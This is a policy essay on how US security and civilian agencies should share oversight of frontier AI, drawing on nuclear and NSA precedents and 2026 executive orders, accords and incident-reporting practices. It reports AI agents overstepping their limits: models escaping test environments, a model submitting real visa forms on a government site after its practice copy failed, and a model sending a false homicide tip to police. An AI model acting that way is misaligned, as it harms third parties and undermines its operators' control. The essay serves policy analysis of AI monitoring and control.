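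The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that rivalry is a large part of why great powers so seldom treat threats to all of humanity as urgently as threats to themselves. His argument suggests that warnings about loss of control could backfire. Officials who are persuaded that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons may conclude that their own country must have it first.

Securitization theory explains how an issue becomes a security matter, but it cannot show whether the threat is real. Some threats justify emergency measures, and a government that insisted on ordinary procedure might respond too late. Critics such as Didier Bigo, who studies European police and border agencies, add that officials often turn an issue into a security matter through budgets and routines, without dramatic speeches. This has happened with AI too. President Trump's decision to rename the technology drew a lot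 of attention, but an earlier order that let the NSA decide which models count as frontier models did more to change who governs it.

### Atomic energy, 1942 to 1974

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb, is the best evidence for what a security agency can do. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge in September 1942 and had a working bomb in July 1945, at a cost of about $2 billion. A civilian department would have struggled to match that speed. The Army was less successful at keeping the design secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949.

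After World War II, the War Department supported a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against it, and on August 1, 1946, President Truman signed a different law. Under that law, the Atomic Energy Commission, made up of five civilians, took over the laboratories and factories on January 1, 1947.

The secrecy continued under civilian control. Under the new law, information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the commission released it. The law also stopped most cooperation with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb and built its own by 1952. In April 1947 a commission official ordered that no document about experiments on people be released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

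The commission behaved the same way about fallout. Thousands of sheep died in Utah and Nevada after nuclear tests in 1953. The commission denied that its tests were to blame, and the government won the ranchers' lawsuit in 1956. In 1982 the same judge found that the government had deceived the court, though an appeals court overturned the finding. The commission made the bombs and ran the tests, so admitting the harm would have put its own program at risk.

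In 1954 Congress gave the commission a second conflict of interest by telling it both to encourage private nuclear power and to regulate its safety. At public hearings in 1972, some of the government's experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the commission expected. Congress abolished the commission in October 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors from January 1975, and another agency, later absorbed by the Energy Department, took over research and weapons.

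The split did not change attitudes immediately. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission found that the regulator still had some of its predecessor's habit of promoting the industry. No American power reactor has had as serious an accident since.

The plants that made nuclear weapons had no comparable outside regulator after 1974. In June 1989, FBI agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats near Denver, and its operator later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The Energy Department now expects the cleanup of its nuclear sites to cost more than $500 billion. Some of the difference between reactors and weapons plants arose because many of the plants were older and had worked in a hurry with dirtier processes. But for decades the same government had an outside regulator for the reactors and none for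 the weapons plants, and the difference in results is hard to explain by age alone.

Outside regulation has drawbacks too. Supporters of nuclear power blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for making reactors slow and expensive to build, and in 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. If nuclear power would have replaced coal, excessive caution also caused deaths from air pollution.

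### Cybersecurity, from the NSA to a civilian agency

The NSA breaks into foreign communications and protects American ones, and these jobs conflict because both sides often use the same software. When the agency finds a flaw, it can report it, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep it for spying.

The NSA's early advice to civilians was both helpful and harmful. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, adopted a national encryption standard after consulting the NSA. The design resisted a kind of attack that academic researchers published only around 1990. But the NSA had favored a short key (the secret number that unlocks a message). In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found the right key in under three days by trying possible keys until one worked.

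President Reagan expanded the NSA's authority over government computer security in 1984. Members of Congress objected to a spy agency overseeing civilian systems, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 returned responsibility for unclassified systems to the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST. The agency still depended on the NSA's experts. In 2006 it approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain numbers in the method could have built in a back door. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden greatly strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so.

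The worst known failure came from a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft in early 2017 after losing control of its hacking tools, and Microsoft released a patch in March. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many victims had not installed the patch, so the NSA was not solely responsible, but they would have had years longer to install it if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it.

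Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency inside Homeland Security, in November 2018. Since 2021 CISA has published a list of flaws that hackers are known to be using. Federal civilian agencies have to fix these flaws by a deadline, but for most companies the list is only advice. In 2020 a private security company, FireEye, found Russian hackers who had spent months inside federal networks without CISA or the NSA noticing.

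A civilian agency is also easier to weaken. President Trump fired CISA's first director in November 2020 after he vouched for the security of that month's election, and in 2025 the agency lost about a third of its staff. Britain instead put its public cybersecurity center inside GCHQ, an intelligence agency, in 2016. The center publishes warnings and has a good reputation with companies, so a security agency can do this work openly if it has a separate public office.

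### The arrangements of late 2026

American policy now involves the security agencies closely but gives the government very little power over companies. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, gave officials from the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a secret test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

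Keeping the test secret is reasonable, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and an enemy could learn what the NSA considers difficult. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The test measures only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at breaking into computers might never meet the threshold. The order explicitly does not authorize officials to require a license before a company releases a model.

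On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. The definition could matter more than the name, because if it covers everything from spam filters to frontier models, lawmakers will need another term for the few systems that might escape control.

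The same day, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies released a voluntary accord one page long. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

- monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks or enters systems in unintended ways
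- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks it independently
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports

This covers loss of control more directly than anything in Directive 3000.09, but enforcement is weak. According to Stan, the accord has no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. An outside auditor may also hesitate to criticize a company that chooses and pays it, as accounting firms sometimes have.

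Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Voluntary rules are useful when a technology changes every few months, since executives can revise them much faster than Congress can amend a law, but executives can also abandon them just as fast.

### The Super Intelligence Force

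On October 4, Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force that reports to him and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton, the national intelligence director, is the chair. The wider membership includes the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The leaders divided the work at their first formal meeting on October 15 (Reuters, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026).

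| Task | Who leads it | That person's main job |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the accord | Jay Clayton, with Sean Cairncross | Director of national intelligence; national cyber director |
| Reports of AI incidents | Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Head of the government's personnel office |
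| Study of AI risks | David Sacks | Presidential adviser |

None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, whose institute has tested frontier models since 2024. The Force is therefore a security-led body with civilian members, though an unusually weak one. Stan pointed out that it has no budget or legal authority. Its leaders can use only the powers of their own agencies, and Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) also describes a focus on existing law.

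Existing law might give the accord some force. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a company that advertised independent audits and did not commission them could face a case. But that company would be safer promising nothing, as Microsoft and Amazon did when they declined to sign. Ferguson is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The accord depends on outside evaluators, and some may now hesitate to take on that work.

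The Force has 120 days from the October meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), which would make the deadline February 12, 2027. In its first weeks the Force adopted a charter, commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification of incidents. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The leaders discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton had said beforehand that the Force would assess risks while preventing overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

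The warning followed a disclosure by Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

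The day after the Force met, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for such cases. They define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent, the agencies classify the event differently. They also want reports of near misses, tamper-resistant logs, and an investigation of the cause before the system runs again. The practices are a serious attempt to collect evidence about loss of control from real events, and civilian and intelligence agencies wrote them together.

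Michael's role in the reporting system creates a problem, though. A candid report explains what failed and when the company found out, which is useful to engineers but also, as Hoefer points out, to prosecutors and plaintiffs. Michael designs the system and also helps decide which models the Pentagon buys, and he negotiated for the department before it blacklisted Anthropic. Ferguson, who enforces the law against companies, is also on the Force.

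The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar difficulty in the 1970s when it asked pilots to report their own mistakes, because pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports and removing the names. Pilots and others have since sent in more than two million reports. Removing names would protect AI companies less, because they are fewer and easier to identify than pilots. But they could still report to an agency that neither buys their products nor sues them.

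### Telling the government first

By December 2026, two AI companies had told the US government about a discovery with obvious military value. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies informed the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They consider the flaws no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have them.

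The government had issued two notices on December 2. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three agencies, including the NSA, jointly said that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements can be true, because a flaw that only a powerful government could exploit would endanger state secrets long before it endangered shoppers. But readers could not tell whether this explained the difference, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

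Secrecy made sense in this case because publishing the method would have helped attackers before banks and hospitals could change their systems. The companies themselves need until the first half of 2027 to finish. A civilian regulator without cleared staff could have contributed little. The NSA also handled this discovery far better than the Windows flaw. It urged everyone to adopt the safer standards, even though it breaks foreign codes and had an obvious reason to say nothing.

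That comparison makes the NSA look somewhat better than it should, because two private companies already knew about the weaknesses and could have made them public. Outsiders also can't tell how long the government knew before it warned people, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. An intelligence agency could have read a good deal of foreign traffic in that time. There is no evidence that the NSA did so, but the information available to the public can't rule it out.

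Voluntary reporting worked because both companies wanted to cooperate, and reporting a flaw in other people's systems is easier than reporting one's own failure. In July, a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, and the police heard about it only in October.

### Three ways to divide the work

| Design | Who has supported it | What it offers | What it costs |
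|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies lead | A congressional commission on China, for building AGI; the Trump administration, for hacking tests and incident reports | Speed, secret knowledge and money | Agencies judge tools they use, and outsiders cannot check them |
| A civilian regulator with cleared staff | Gladstone AI; Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Public rules and the power to stop a release | A new law, a large budget and slower releases |
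| Separate agencies for testing and use | The Biden administration, in part | Testers who gain nothing from a favorable result | Duplicated work and disputes over access |

The boldest proposal for security leadership came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before China does. A government laboratory could protect model weights better than a company can, and officials could halt a dangerous experiment without negotiating with shareholders, but those same officials would be racing to build AGI first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival would not wait for such a project to succeed and might sabotage it. The Trump administration's version of security leadership is much milder, since companies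 still build the models and decide whether to cooperate.

A civilian regulator would have power over companies. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 under which the Energy Department would test advanced models, in classified settings where necessary. A company that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department has the necessary clearances and computers, but it also builds AI for its own scientists and designs nuclear weapons, so it would be judging some technology it uses. Gladstone's proposal for a new agency avoids that conflict, but the agency would have to be built from scratch.

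The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget gives some idea of what an AI regulator might cost. The commission spends more than $900 million a year and recovers most of it through fees on the companies it regulates. The American AI safety institute had up to $10 million in 2024. A regulator for a handful of AI companies would not need thousands of inspectors, but it would have to pay people who can earn far more at the companies they inspect. It might also come to depend on those companies for expertise and start to see problems their way, as the investigators of Three Mile Island found that nuclear regulators had.

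In the third design, security agencies keep using AI, but a separate body decides whether it is safe enough. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 partly attempted this by giving the civilian institute the lead in voluntary tests. Congress had applied the same idea to weapons in 1983, when it created an independent testing office inside the Pentagon because it did not trust the armed services to judge equipment they wanted to buy. Hegseth's cuts to that office show how little protection a separate office has if its head answers to the person who wants the weapons. A testing body outside the department, with its own budget from Congress, would be harder to weaken, though CISA's losses show that it would still be vulnerable.

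Testers outside the Pentagon would need access to classified systems, and the people who run those systems could delay the testers or withhold information. Outside testers would also know less about combat, so they might reject a model for an error rate that a commander would accept because the alternative is worse. One remedy is to let testers publish their results or report them to Congress, while the secretary keeps the power to deploy the system anyway through a written decision. The secretary could then act in an emergency but could not present a failed test as a success.

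The nuclear and cybersecurity precedents favor this third design. The Atomic Energy Commission was civilian and still hid the harm its tests did, and the NSA kept secret a software flaw that it could have helped fix, so conflicting duties within an agency did more damage than military status or access to secrets. But these are only two cases from one country, and in both the government had years to correct its mistakes. It took 27 years to replace the Atomic Energy Commission with separate agencies.

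There may not be that much time. If models improve as fast as they did in 2026, a regulator that takes three years to set up would begin by testing systems that nobody expected when Congress wrote its powers. That is a reason to start with agencies that already exist. Congress could give NIST's testing institute cleared staff and a legal right to examine frontier models. The NSA could supply classified knowledge but would not decide the result. Incident reports could also go to the institute. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A rule like that would help the institute anticipate changes.

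Congress would still have to decide what happens when a model fails testing. The June order gives officials no power to stop a release, and the accord lets the company decide whether to release the model. An institute that could only report its findings would be like the British testers in 2024, who could find faults in a model but not stop its release.
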